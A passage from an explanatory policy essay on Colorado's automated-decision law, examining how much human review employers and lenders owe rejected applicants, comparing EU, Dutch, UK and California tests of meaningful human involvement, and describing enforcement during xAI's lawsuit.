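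A company largely decides its own capacity and the availability of its reviewers, whereas harm, cost and the value of the evidence depend on the case under review. For example, two lenders might each refuse 10,000 people a year, one with five reviewers and the other with none because it dismissed them when it bought the software. The second could cite its lack of qualified staff, although its customers suffer the same harm. TD Bank's managers also treated the number of staff as fixed when they decided how many alerts to raise.

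The burden of proof limits this excuse somewhat, because a company would have to produce evidence of the shortage. The option of using outside reviewers limits it further, since a company that could hire a qualified person but won't pay for one doesn't have a shortage. The drafts' presumption for basic needs would be stricter still, because it is much harder to prove that something is "financially impossible" than that it is inconvenient. But the drafts' examples of basic needs don't include a job, and Crenshaw asked the Department to confirm that employment isn't automatically one. Rejected applicants would therefore probably have to rely on the general list of factors, where a company's own staffing carries more weight.

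One way to close the gap would be to compare the time reviews take with the time the software saves. Suppose a large employer receives 20,000 applications a year, and its ranking tool saves ten minutes on each, or about 3,300 hours. It rejects 19,800 people. If 5% of them ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 495 hours, or about 15% of the time saved. The employer could hardly argue that this was too much work, even if it had kept only a few reviewers.

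If 40% asked for a review, the reviews would take 3,960 hours, more than the software had saved. Requests could reach that level once people can have AI write them. A limit on reviews would then make sense, but the employer should apply it according to the likely harm and the strength of the evidence, and publish how many requests it refuses. EPIC didn't discuss commercial reasonableness in its July comments, but in October it warned that companies could use parts of the draft rules to evade their responsibilities.

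### Tests of human involvement elsewhere

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a general right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents, but the person can then ask for human intervention and contest the decision. The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person at the end of the process. In 2023, the EU's highest court made it harder to avoid the rule this way when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. This resembles Colorado's "material influence" test, but Colorado doesn't require such heavy reliance.

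The Dutch data protection authority says in its guidance that human intervention must contribute meaningfully to the decision and not be merely symbolic. It warns that time pressure or an unclear screen can affect the result, so an employer with a competent reviewer can still fail the test because of how it organises the work.

British law now treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. In 2026 the ICO reported that employers tended to describe their automated recruitment tools as decision support, although often nobody had read the rejected applications. As with the applicant in 250th place, a recruiter who carefully reads the software's shortlist is meaningfully involved in choosing whom to hire, but not in rejecting everyone else.

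The ICO's guidance also calls for manageable caseloads. This is useful because a regulator can check a caseload before anything goes wrong, whereas Colorado's condition about time comes up only when a company tries to rebut the presumption. "Manageable" still has to be defined as a number, which an employer could get by timing a sample of proper reviews.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, which include many recruitment tools, so that people can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a maximum caseload. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for recruitment and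 similar uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

California's rules take effect on the same day as Colorado's law, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different". According to the law firm Akin Gump, California regulates technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer can avoid the rules if the person deciding knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The employment law firm Littler notes that such review may be impractical when software ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs.

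Colorado has no such blanket exception for decisions that a person has reviewed, according to BCLP's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026). A manager who studies a candidate's file and then lets a high score settle a close decision would probably satisfy California's test. Colorado's law would still cover the tool, because the score was more than a minor factor. This lower threshold is sensible because the main consequences of crossing it are a notice and a right to ask for a review. It would be harder to defend if crossing it barred the employer from using the tool.

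### Enforcement during xAI's lawsuit

Colorado's rules have been adopted but are not yet final. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the attorney general must first issue a formal opinion on them, and they are then filed with the secretary of state. They become final 20 days after publication.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and companies will have to comply from then, but the state may be unable to enforce it for some time. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging the law in federal court and has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, or until about 17 December, to ask the judge to block it. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after the judge rules on that request. As of early December, there was no report that xAI had made the request.

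Enforcement may be lenient even after that. The attorney general has said the office will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw wanted a binding delay of at least twelve months, because such a statement doesn't limit what the office does later. The law gives individuals no new right to sue, so a rejected applicant who gets no review will mostly depend on the attorney general to act.

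Until 2030 the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, if a correction is possible. EPIC wants the Department to say that correction is rarely possible, because by then another person has usually taken the job or the flat. That is true of the individual decision, but a company can still use the 60 days to hire reviewers and reopen the other cases it should have reviewed. The attorney general could treat a violation as corrected only once the company has done both.
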